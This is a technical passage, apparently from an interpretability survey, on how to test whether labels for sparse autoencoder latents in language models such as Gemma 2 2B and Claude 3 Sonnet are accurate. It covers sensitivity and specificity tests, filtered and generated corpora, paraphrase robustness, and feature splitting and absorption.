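Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen latents out of the roughly 16,000 in a Gemma Scope SAE, using their own labels and those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. They also tested neurons from the underlying model, Gemma 2 2B.

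| Measure | Latents, own labels | Latents, Neuronpedia labels | Neurons, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Changing the labels alone moved clarity by 0.14 and purity by 0.09, so a low score does not show that the latents are bad. The latents had higher purity than the neurons, in line with the rubric results for Claude 3 Sonnet, but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to labels that are close to the concept but not precise enough to activate the latent.

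One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". The label scores high on purity and responsiveness because the strongly activating passages contain the word and few of the other passages mention belts. It scores low on clarity because most sentences that a model writes about belts don't use the expression.

Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels had the top 10% of simulation scores were only slightly better than the average neuron on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Selecting labels by simulation score would therefore have reduced purity, which is one aspect of specificity.

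### Tests that replace the label with examples

A low detection score can mean that the latent has no clear pattern or that the label describes the pattern badly. To separate these causes, some tests replace the label shown to the judge with examples that activate the latent.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, describes intruder detection, in which a judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 latents, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, though the human judges were the study's own authors.

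If a latent scores well on intruder detection but badly on ordinary detection, the problem is likely its label, and a better one probably exists. If it scores badly on both, rewriting the label is less likely to help. Like any test built on a latent's activating examples, intruder detection can't reveal cases where the concept is present but the latent doesn't activate.

Anthropic described two related tests in August 2024. The contrastive test came from a puzzle about latents that seemed to have clear meanings. A "flower" latent, for instance, might fire on a description of one kind of flower and not another. Claude wrote pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis or planned obsolescence. When a latent fired on one sentence of a pair, the judge studied other examples that activated the latent and guessed which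 of the two sentences it had fired on. The score excludes pairs where the latent fired on neither sentence, so it does not measure how often the latent misses a concept.

In the sort test, the judge is given the strongest examples of two latents and decides which latent another passage is more likely to activate. This is easy when one latent is about DNA and the other is about football, but much harder when both are about flowers. A failure in the harder case shows that the examples don't reveal how the two latents differ.

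Anthropic's researchers chose from many possible versions of these tests, keeping those whose scores improved most reliably as the SAE's training loss fell. This is a sensible way to remove noisy measures if a lower loss means better latents, as their earlier work suggested. But the scores from tests chosen this way can't be independent evidence that a lower loss means better latents.

### Harder negatives

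The most direct way to expose a label that is too broad is to test it on passages that resemble those where the latent fires but leave it silent, instead of on random silent passages. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a latent that fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in ordinary English, so the label "typo" would have been too broad. But it fired on division by zero and invalid function input too, so "typo in code" was too narrow, and they settled on errors in code.

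EleutherAI automated the search for counterexamples by taking them from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 random passages where the labeled latent doesn't fire and, separately, on up to 50 where it doesn't fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a similar comparison with people, who read a label and choose between a text that strongly activates the latent and a text with a similar meaning that doesn't activate it at all.

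*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses labels that fit several latents equally well. It proposes a score that pairs a text activating the labeled latent with a text activating one of its neighbors (the latents that most often fire in the same places). The score is the share of pairs in which the judge finds that the labeled latent's text matches the label better. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as many judge calls as one detection score. Since neighbors often fire together, the tester must also check that the labeled latent is silent on the neighbor's text.

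Asking a judge to penalize vague wording takes less work. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells its judge to give low marks to unusably broad labels and to be wary of words like "things" and "terms". This removes the worst labels, but the judge sees only activating examples. If a latent activates on "under someone's belt", the short, concrete label "belt" would fit every example, and the judge would have no evidence that it is too broad.

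A score on hard negatives is not a sensitivity, because the sample is enriched with near misses, but weighting the score by how often such tokens occur can give an upper limit on sensitivity. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens with a specificity of 0.95, so its hits make up 0.095% of all tokens. A neighbor fires on another 0.2% of tokens, where the first latent is silent, and an accurate judge finds the labeled concept in 40% of them. Those misses make up 0.08% of all tokens, so the first latent's sensitivity is at most 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.08), or about 0.54. It could be much lower, because the concept may also occur where neither latent fires.

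## Testing sensitivity with filtered corpora and generated text

To measure a latent's sensitivity, a tester needs instances of the concept found without using the latent. A short program can find Arabic script but not text about neuroscience, so for topics like this researchers have a language model either filter instances from ordinary text or write new ones. Published tests on filtered text suggest that some of the best-known latents fail to fire on most instances of their concept, while tests on text generated to resemble a latent's own activating examples suggest that most latents rarely fail to fire. Both results can be right, because they measure firing on different sets of text.

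### Filtering ordinary text for a concept

In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested how often four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fire when their concepts come up in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues had rated the specificity of the same four latents two months earlier. The new test needed text that contained each concept in its usual forms and proportions. A model that rates existing text only has to recognise the concept, but it would have to get those proportions right if it wrote the text itself.

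The researchers' prompt gave Claude a text sample and a "potentially fuzzy concept". Claude first wrote out its reasoning, considering how often the text mentions or alludes to the concept and how central the concept is to its meaning. It then gave a relevance score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the prompt on snippets that activate the brain science latent. Different versions of Claude ranked the snippets similarly and rarely differed by more than two points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing ratings. The researchers also checked ratings by hand and found them reassuring.

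Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, about 20 million tokens in all, for each of the four concepts. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the latent was active on any token in them. The model under study processed each snippet within a context of 2,048 tokens, so a lack of context is unlikely to have kept the latent from activating.

These rules favour the latent, because one active token in 128 counts as a hit and the high cutoff excludes passing mentions and borderline cases.

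### What the labelled latents missed

The Golden Gate Bridge concept was too rare to test. For the other three concepts, the labelled latents did not activate on most of the snippets that Claude had rated 9 or 10.

The brain science latent did not fire on a passage about proteins that stop axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, from growing through scar tissue. Claude rated the passage 10. The transit infrastructure latent did not fire on a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attraction latent did not fire on what seems to be documentary narration about Angkor Wat. Claude rated both texts 9.

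Some of these misses are more convincing than others. The axon passage is clearly about neuroscience. In the Angkor Wat case, the label in the prompt was "Monuments and popular tourist destinations". According to Claude's reasoning, the text never explicitly discusses tourism, but the narrator's trip "to the skies" counts as a typical tourist activity. A strict reader might agree that the passage fits "monuments" but not "tourist destinations".

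Overly generous ratings lower the measured sensitivity, because a latent shouldn't fire on text that isn't about its concept. Suppose 800 of the 160,000 snippets are about a topic, and the judge wrongly gives a 9 or 10 to 0.1% of the others. The filtered set then contains 159 snippets that don't belong, and a perfect latent has a measured sensitivity of 0.83. That figure would fall below 0.5 only if the judge let in more than 800 wrong snippets. Errors on that scale would have been obvious in the hand checks, so most of the failures to fire must come from the latents or their labels.

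The researchers then counted how many of the filtered snippets each latent in the SAE fired on. The labelled latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%. In an SAE with a million latents, that means between 1,000 and 100,000 others fired on more of the snippets.

Many of those other latents probably have little to do with the concept. A latent that fires on a random 2% of all tokens fires at least once in 92% of 128-token snippets, whatever they are about. A fairer ranking would compare each latent's firing rate on the filtered snippets with its rate on snippets that the judge rated 0.

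The top-ranked latents illustrate the problem. The most responsive latent for brain science seemed to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in studies with human subjects, which may not concern the brain. The researchers couldn't interpret the most responsive latent for transit infrastructure and labelled it "unknown".

The tourist attraction snippets gave a much better result. Latent 1M/11480, which responds to descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 but missed some with lower ratings. It comes closer to covering the label than the latent that was originally given that label, which suggests that choosing a latent by its most striking examples is a poor way to find the most sensitive one.

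Its perfect score is probably a little too high, though, because the researchers chose it as the best of a very large number of latents on the same snippets. If the filtered set had 30 snippets, about four in every 100 latents with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would catch them all. Anyone who searches for a sensitive latent this way should measure the chosen latent again on new snippets.

### How groups of latents covered the snippets

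When one latent misses a snippet, others may respond to the concept in it. Turner, Jermyn and Batson looked at latents that were active on tokens the labelled latents had missed. They found one that seems to prefer tokens very close to the word "brain", where the original brain science latent is often inactive. Such complementary latents were somewhat specific to the concept, particularly in the SAE with more latents.

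They also took the 50 latents that fired on the most snippets for each concept and plotted which snippets each one covered. The plots show bands, because many latents fire on the same snippets and fail to fire on the same others. The researchers infer that the filter had collected several types of text under one concept, and that the model represents these types quite differently. The axon passage fits this explanation, since the molecular biology of nerve cells and a review of a popular book about the mind are both "brain science" but have little else in common.

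They conclude that the sensitivity of a single latent does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept. But even with a group of interpretable latents, they could not account for every clear instance. They say that in the worst case, the SAE may fail to capture the breadth of what the model has learned about the topic.

A group of latents can have high total coverage by chance. If each of 50 latents fired on a random tenth of the snippets, together they would cover 99.5% of them. The group's coverage therefore needs a comparison, such as its coverage of snippets on other topics or the coverage of a random group with similar firing rates.

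### Writing text from the label

Filtering takes a lot of computation. Four labels required 640,000 ratings, and rare concepts need many more. If a concept occurs in one snippet in 100,000, a judge has to rate about 10 million snippets to find 100 instances. A language model can instead write 100 passages about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels this way on ordinary neurons. GPT-4 had labelled about 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL for OpenAI's simulation study. Huang and colleagues drew 300 from the 0.6% whose simulation scores were at least 0.8, so their labels were among the best available.

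They treated each label as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for strings such as "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases from the set and put each one in a sentence. They counted the neuron as firing if its activation was above zero on any token of the phrase. To measure specificity, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the label.

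On average, sensitivity was 0.64 (which the paper calls precision), specificity was 0.50 (which it calls recall) and F1 was 0.56. The neurons did not fire on more than a third of the phrases that their labels describe, and half of their firings were on other text. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid, so invalid sentences account for few of these errors.

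Some of the misses are strange. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and a neuron for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Huang, Geiger and colleagues use an imaginary neuron to explain how labels with such high simulation scores can fail so often. The neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten passages, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of passages, the chance that any of the five random ones contains it is about 0.5%, so the score almost never reflects the error. When a model writes test sentences from the label, about half contain "2001", so the measured sensitivity is about 0.5.

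Because a generated list gives common and rare members of the concept equal weight, it is good for finding the parts of a label that a neuron doesn't cover, but it can't show how much those parts matter in practice. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001" in real text, the neuron would fire on 90% of the label's actual occurrences.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues also trained a probe on the combined activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the label under test. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons. With one neuron each, the scores were 0.60 and 0.29. The labels therefore had less to do with a probe's success as the group grew.

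### Labels for SAE latents

More recent studies have applied the same idea to SAE latents, and their results depend heavily on the label. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared labels in the style of Neuronpedia with labels from its own system, in which language models propose a label, write texts to test it and revise it based on the resulting activations. The study tested ten units in each of four layers in three models. For one of the models, the units came from a transcoder, a related network that predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input.

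For the Neuronpedia-style labels, 9% to 75% of the generated texts succeeded, depending on the model and layer, with an average of 30% over the twelve combinations. For the revised labels, the range was 23% to 97% and the average was 59%. The revised labels did better in every combination, though ten units are too few to say much about any one layer.

A text counted as a success only if it brought the latent above half of its maximum activation, so these percentages are not sensitivities in the usual sense. With a threshold of zero, the success rates would be at least as high and probably higher.

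The original Neuronpedia-style label for one unit, "English negative contractions using 'n't'", was too broad, because the unit fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". The unit's sensitivity to its label rose sharply after the label was revised, although the unit itself had not changed.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports newer figures with the same half-of-maximum threshold. Across two layers in each of three models, 16% to 38% of texts generated from Neuronpedia's default labels succeeded. The range rose to 19% to 56% with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and to 27% to 58% with labels by a model trained to write them. In one example, the latent responds to the programming language Dart, but its default label described "coding syntax and elements related to web development", and a passage about HTML written from that label gave an activation of zero.

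The training in *SAEExplainer* rewards labels whose texts activate the latent strongly, which could favour labels that are too narrow. One latent was first labelled "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that label succeeded. After training, the label was about the building and commissioning of ships, especially the Royal Navy's, including cancelled orders and what became of each ship. Every text written from it succeeded. The new label may be exactly right. But if the latent also fires on American destroyers, a label restricted to the Royal Navy could still get a perfect score, because the test contains only texts that fit the label. Narrowing a label usually raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a tester should measure both after every revision.

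Vague labels are another difficulty, because the measured sensitivity then depends on what the generator chooses to write about. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels. Given the label "mentions of pizza and related food items", one generator may write about mozzarella and another about lasagne. They also point to labels of the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leave it unclear whether a question mark should count.

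Bias in the model that generates the texts can also affect the test. Puri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their clarity score and give language as an example. A model may treat a latent for a concept in English as a latent for the concept in any language, and if the generator then writes only in English, its texts will never expose the mistake. Generated passages are probably also more explicit than natural ones. A model writing about neuroscience will tend to use words like "brain" and "neuron", whereas the axon passage never mentions the brain.

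### Writing text from activating examples

In all of these tests, a low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the latent is unreliable. Tian and colleagues wanted to measure the latent alone, so their four-step method leaves out the label.

1. Run the model over 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and collect 15 examples on which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each example is cut to ten tokens on either side of the firing, with the activating tokens marked.
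2. Show the 15 examples to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts like them. The prompt tells it to keep whatever the examples have in common and to vary only what they vary.
3. Run the model on the new texts.
4. Compute the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

All ten texts come from one query, because separate queries gave less varied results. In early experiments, the researchers added an automatic label to the prompt, and the new texts activated the latent less often. They think this is because such labels are sometimes too general. They write that the method measures sensitivity "as if we had a perfect explanation", meaning one precise enough to produce indistinguishable examples.

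The test includes only latents that pass the two filters described earlier, for rarity and for dependence on context. In the widest SAEs, about 79% of latents failed.

Filtering out latents that often fail to activate on their own shortened examples greatly increases measured sensitivity. Across 112 smaller SAEs, the filter raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983. In one set of SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, it removed 58% of the latents and raised sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.98. The unfiltered figures are too low because they include latents that need more context than the short texts provide. But the filtered figures are hard to generalize from, because the filter may also remove latents that are erratic on full-length text.

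### Clear labels and unreliable latents

Tian and colleagues looked most closely at one SAE with a width of a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents, and 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity, though scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The correlation between sensitivity and an automatic label score was only 0.24. Of 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they fired on no more than half of the texts written to resemble their own examples. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. When sensitivity was high but the label score was low, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from noise in the label score.

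Ten texts per latent measure sensitivity only coarsely. If a latent fires on five of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 0.24 to 0.76. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time, so if all 1,347 latents had that sensitivity, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance. Some of the 82 are therefore probably more sensitive than measured. Chance can't explain the 23, because fewer than one in 10,000 latents with a sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on two texts or fewer.

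Short texts can, however, explain some of the lowest scores. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the latent, and these texts failed more often. Eight latents with label scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues say three of them may have scored zero because the generated passages began with the target words.

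### Whether the failed texts were good examples

If GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that did not fit the pattern in the activating examples, the latent's failure to fire on them would not be an error. Tian and colleagues checked for this by having people rate 102 texts. Each rater saw several activating examples for a latent and one new text, without knowing where the text came from, and rated it as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. All the latents had label scores of at least 0.9, so the raters could see what the examples had in common.

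| Source of the new text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the latent, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Real activating example | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All unrelated or weakly related |

The failed texts did almost as well as the real ones, which is good evidence that most of the misses are genuine. But there were only 24 real examples, so the 83% has a confidence interval of 64% to 93%, and the gap between the two groups could be considerably wider than four points. At least one rater was also a co-author of the study, although the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

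Even if every failed text that fell short of "indistinguishable" was a bad example, removing those texts would change the scores little. If a latent fires on five of ten texts, removing 21% of the five failures leaves about four and raises the sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.56. A score of 0.20 would rise to 0.24.

The texts could instead have been too easy because the generator copied the examples. Tian and colleagues checked for this by looking for shared runs of tokens that ended on the activating token. Runs of five or more tokens appeared in 3.1% of pairs containing a generated text and a real example, 3.7% of pairs of real examples, and 4.3% of pairs of generated texts. Copying therefore seems to be rare, though this check would not detect a generator that reworded the same idea ten times.

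A human rating of "indistinguishable" can also overlook a difference that affects the latent, because people judge meaning and style, while the latent may depend on something they don't notice, such as how the tokenizer splits a word. The latent can then get a low score even though it responds consistently to that property. The low score still matters to anyone relying on the label, because the latent stays inactive on some text the label describes.

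### Why the two methods give such different pictures

Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested their latents against broad labels, and Tian and colleagues tested theirs against the latents' past firings. These two tests can give very different results for the same latent, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a latent has the label "neuroscience" but responds to one part of the subject, such as books and courses about the brain. Let w be the share of all neuroscience text that belongs to this part, r the latent's firing rate on that part, and u its firing rate on the rest. Then

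sensitivity to the label = wr + (1 − w)u

If w is 0.10, r is 0.95 and u is 0.02, the sensitivity to the label is 0.113. A filtered corpus would give about this figure, so the latent would seem to miss almost nine tenths of its concept. Texts modelled on the latent's activating examples would all be about books and courses, so they would give a sensitivity of r, or 0.95. Texts written from the label would give a figure in between, depending on how often the generator chose books and courses.

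If u is close to zero, dividing the filtered result by the example-based one gives an estimate of w, the share of the label that the latent covers. Here, 0.113 / 0.95 is 0.12, close to the true 0.10. If the filtered result were still 0.113 but the example-based one were also low, narrowing the label would help much less, because the latent would activate unreliably even on its own kind of text.

The choice of latents widens the gap further. Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested three hand-picked latents with very broad labels, while Tian and colleagues tested thousands, but only after removing every latent that was rare or needed a long context. Tian and colleagues' examples also favour strong activations, so the generated texts resemble what activates a latent strongly rather than weakly. However, the snippets in the filtered corpus were several times as long as the generated texts, which gave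 the latents more chances to fire and makes the low sensitivities there more striking.

No study seems to have run both tests on the same latents. Puri and colleagues come closest: they measured clarity on texts written from the label and responsiveness on natural text. They found a cluster of latents with low clarity and moderate to high scores on natural text. However, they sampled the natural passages from several levels of the latent's activation, so their comparison does not include a filtered corpus in the sense used here.

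### Rewording, translation and small edits

Three studies from 2026 start with a text on which the latent fires and change it while keeping its meaning. This method doesn't rely on the label or on uncertain output from a generator, and the original and changed texts differ in a known way.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* measures how often latents stay active when a text is paraphrased. In a TopK SAE trained on GPT-2, latents that were active on more than half of inputs stayed active 95.6% of the time. Latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active only 58.5% of the time, and 46.7% on a larger set of new texts. The failures were concentrated among latents that had scored just high enough to be in the top k. Those closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. One latent fell from 128th place, the lowest active rank, to 155th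 after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

Such a miss is weak evidence about whether the model still represents the concept, since a slight shift in the scores is enough to cause it. The study also warns that sensitivity to paraphrase is "not a semantic oracle", because some latents may properly respond to the words or grammar that a paraphrase changes. For example, a latent for the word "purchase" should not activate when the text uses "buy" instead. The figures come from activations averaged over all the tokens of each text, so they don't apply directly to single tokens.

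Karne had native speakers check the paraphrases. They accepted 96% of the English ones unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is the most telling, because a program can convert one into the other without changing the wording. At the deepest layer he tested, latents missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. In an early layer, the two rates were almost equal.

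Karne reads each latent only at the last token of a sentence. A latent that fires on a leader's name mid-sentence but not at the last token counts as a miss, so the miss rates would probably be lower if any token could count. This matters less for the comparison between alphabets, because both use the same rule. His latents are also likely to be more robust than average, because he selected them for firing in both English and Russian.

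Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, made even smaller edits. They took a sentence such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives before the noun, and checked which of the latents active on the noun stayed active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a latent for shovels should stay active. They found a substantial mismatch between how much the set of active latents changed and how much people thought the concept had changed. They also note that a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so it has to drop some whenever new ones enter. This constraint therefore causes some of the misses in such an SAE.

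These edits can only reveal misses in text similar to text on which the latent already fires. For example, a latent that never fires on text about molecular neuroscience could still fire on every paraphrase of a book review.

### Which test to use for which question

| Question | Suitable test | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| How much of this concept does the latent catch in real text? | Filtered corpus | Rare concepts, errors by the judge, instances too subtle for the judge to recognise |
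| Does the label describe text that activates the latent? | Text written from the label | The generator's habits, no information on how common each case is, a bias towards narrow labels |
| Does the latent fire reliably on its own kind of text? | Text written from activating examples | Parts of the concept where the latent never fires, rare latents, latents that need long contexts |
| Does the latent depend on wording, language or script? | Paraphrases, translations and small edits | Parts of the concept where the latent never fires, latents that should respond to wording |

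Someone building a monitor for harmful requests needs the filtered corpus, which should come from the setting where the monitor will run. If the generated examples covered only one kind of harmful request, a high score on them would not show that the latent detects other kinds. Someone studying how a latent works inside the model may care more about whether it fires consistently on the particular kind of text it detects, and can accept a narrow label if it is accurate.

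For a rare concept, filtering the whole corpus is impractical. The tester can instead use a keyword search to enrich the sample and then reweight the results, as described in the section on samples. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a search for the name would quickly find most passages, but a judge would have to search the remaining text for those that describe the bridge without naming it. The tester can use generated passages to check whether the latent fires on such descriptions at all, but not to estimate how often they occur in the corpus.

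When text has to be generated, the prompt should ask for the kinds of text that a model tends to leave out: other languages, informal writing, technical papers, and passages that never name the concept. It also helps to use different models to write the label and the test passages, because a single model is likely to omit the same cases from both.

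## Feature splitting and absorption: when other latents carry the concept

When a latent misses an instance of its labelled concept, another latent may carry the concept, as happens with the Arabic prefix "al-". In feature splitting, several latents divide a concept into recognisable parts, such as upper-case and lower-case letters. In absorption, one latent appears to cover the whole concept but doesn't activate on scattered instances, which more specific latents carry. A more precise label can describe a split, but a short label can't predict which instances a latent will miss because of absorption.

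### How to detect a split

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noticed that wider SAEs often have more specific latents, a pattern they called feature splitting. A narrow SAE might have one latent for mathematics, and a wider one might have separate latents for algebra and geometry.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting and absorption by asking which letter a token starts with, a question that has an exact answer. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for the letter L. Latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L, such as "LIFT", and latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, such as the "li" in an HTML tag.

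One test for splitting uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The probe may use only k latents, and k increases by one at a time. The k latents are those with the largest weights in an initial probe trained on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. If going from k to k + 1 latents raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, the added latent counts as part of a split.

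For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, every latent after the first added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues say any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate the two patterns well.

The threshold also sets how large a part of the concept must be to count. If a group of latents never fires outside the concept and covers a share s of the concept's instances, the group's F1 is 2s/(1 + s). A latent that covers 85% of the instances has an F1 of 0.92, so adding a second latent that covers the rest raises F1 by 0.08. If the first latent already covers 95%, its F1 is 0.974, and a second latent can raise it by at most 0.026. The test therefore counts large, recognisable parts but not a latent for a single word.

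Feature splitting does little harm once a tester knows about it. Latent 7657 has low sensitivity for "starts with L", but it and the other latent together cover the concept, and each fits a narrower label.

### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption can arise when one concept implies another. For example, any token that represents the specific concept "short" also fits the general concept "starts with S".

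Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors p and c. On the token "short", the model's activation is p + c. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs this exactly, with both latents at an activation of 1. But the "short" latent could instead have the decoder direction (p + c)/√2, which is also a unit vector, and reconstruct p + c by itself at an activation of √2.

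| On the token "short" | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (the L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of latents that fire (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

On other words that start with S, the general latent has an activation of 1 with or without merging. Merging therefore lowers the training loss by 0.59λ whenever "short" occurs and does not raise it elsewhere.

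For this to work, the general latent must not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice. An encoder direction of p − c achieves this, since it gives (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and (p − c) · p = 1 on other S words. The latent in effect detects words that start with S, except for "short".

Training can reach this solution gradually, because every step towards full absorption lowers the penalty. If the specific latent takes over a share δ of the general direction, its activation is √(1 + δ²) and the general latent's activation on "short" falls to 1 − δ. The two activations sum to 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1.

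Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the merged decoder direction is p + c. Its length is 1.41, so the latent needs an activation of only 1, and the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used takes that length into account, so it falls only to 1.41.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but if one latent can encode what would otherwise take two, another latent can fill the freed place among the k active ones and reduce the reconstruction error.

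### The four-feature toy model

To show that hierarchy causes absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The four features were orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. Each input was the sum of the features present, and each SAE had four latents, one for each feature.

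When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, while keeping it in 5% of the inputs. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. The latents for features 2 and 3 still recovered their features perfectly.

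These figures give the latent for feature 0 a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.80, because it does not fire on the 5% of inputs that contain both features.

Less tidy data produced partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires but more weakly. In one variant, the strength of feature 0 varied between inputs. A merged latent can only add the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent has to correct the difference. With both features at a strength of 1, the general latent's activation was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when only feature 0 was present. When feature 0's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent did not fire.

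In another variant, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. When both were present, the general latent still fired, but only at 0.67. With a firing threshold of zero, this weakened activation counts as a hit. An ordinary sensitivity test would therefore not detect partial absorption until someone raised the threshold to remove weak false alarms.

A BatchTopK SAE also showed clear absorption on a slightly larger set of 12 artificial features, so the effect is not limited to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

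### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It detects such tokens with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe on the model's activations classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants of the word such as "SHORT".

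The researchers tested whether latent 1085 carries the general concept there by measuring how much of the probe's "starts with S" direction it contains. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Latent 1085's decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction to the model's activation as latent 6510 does.

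They then tested whether the model uses this component. They gave the model example words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They ablated one latent at that word by setting its activation to zero, and measured how far the correct letter's logit fell relative to the average logit of the other 25 letters. They kept the part of the model's activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors couldn't affect the answer.

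Removing latent 1085, a latent for the word "short", lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the odds of the right letter against a typical wrong one by a factor of about 400. The researchers then took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation. This time, removing the latent had no significant effect, so the earlier drop came from losing that component, which had been supplying the model with the information that the word starts with S.

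This result also matters to people who try to change a model's behaviour through its latents. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the one for another letter. With the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete change on some words to none on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because switching off latent 6510 does nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

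### Calculating the absorption rate

One word can't show how common absorption is, so Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a measurement.

1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations, using 80% of the tokens, and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. Find the letter's main latents with the splitting test, so that a split doesn't count as absorption.
3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
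4. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on the model's spelling answer. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to small changes, approximates this without a separate run for every latent.
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

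The rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 test tokens that start with S. The main latents don't activate on 150 of them, so their sensitivity on these tokens is 0.85. Of those 150 misses, 40 pass step 5, and the method counts them as absorption. The absorption rate is therefore 40/1,000, or 0.04.

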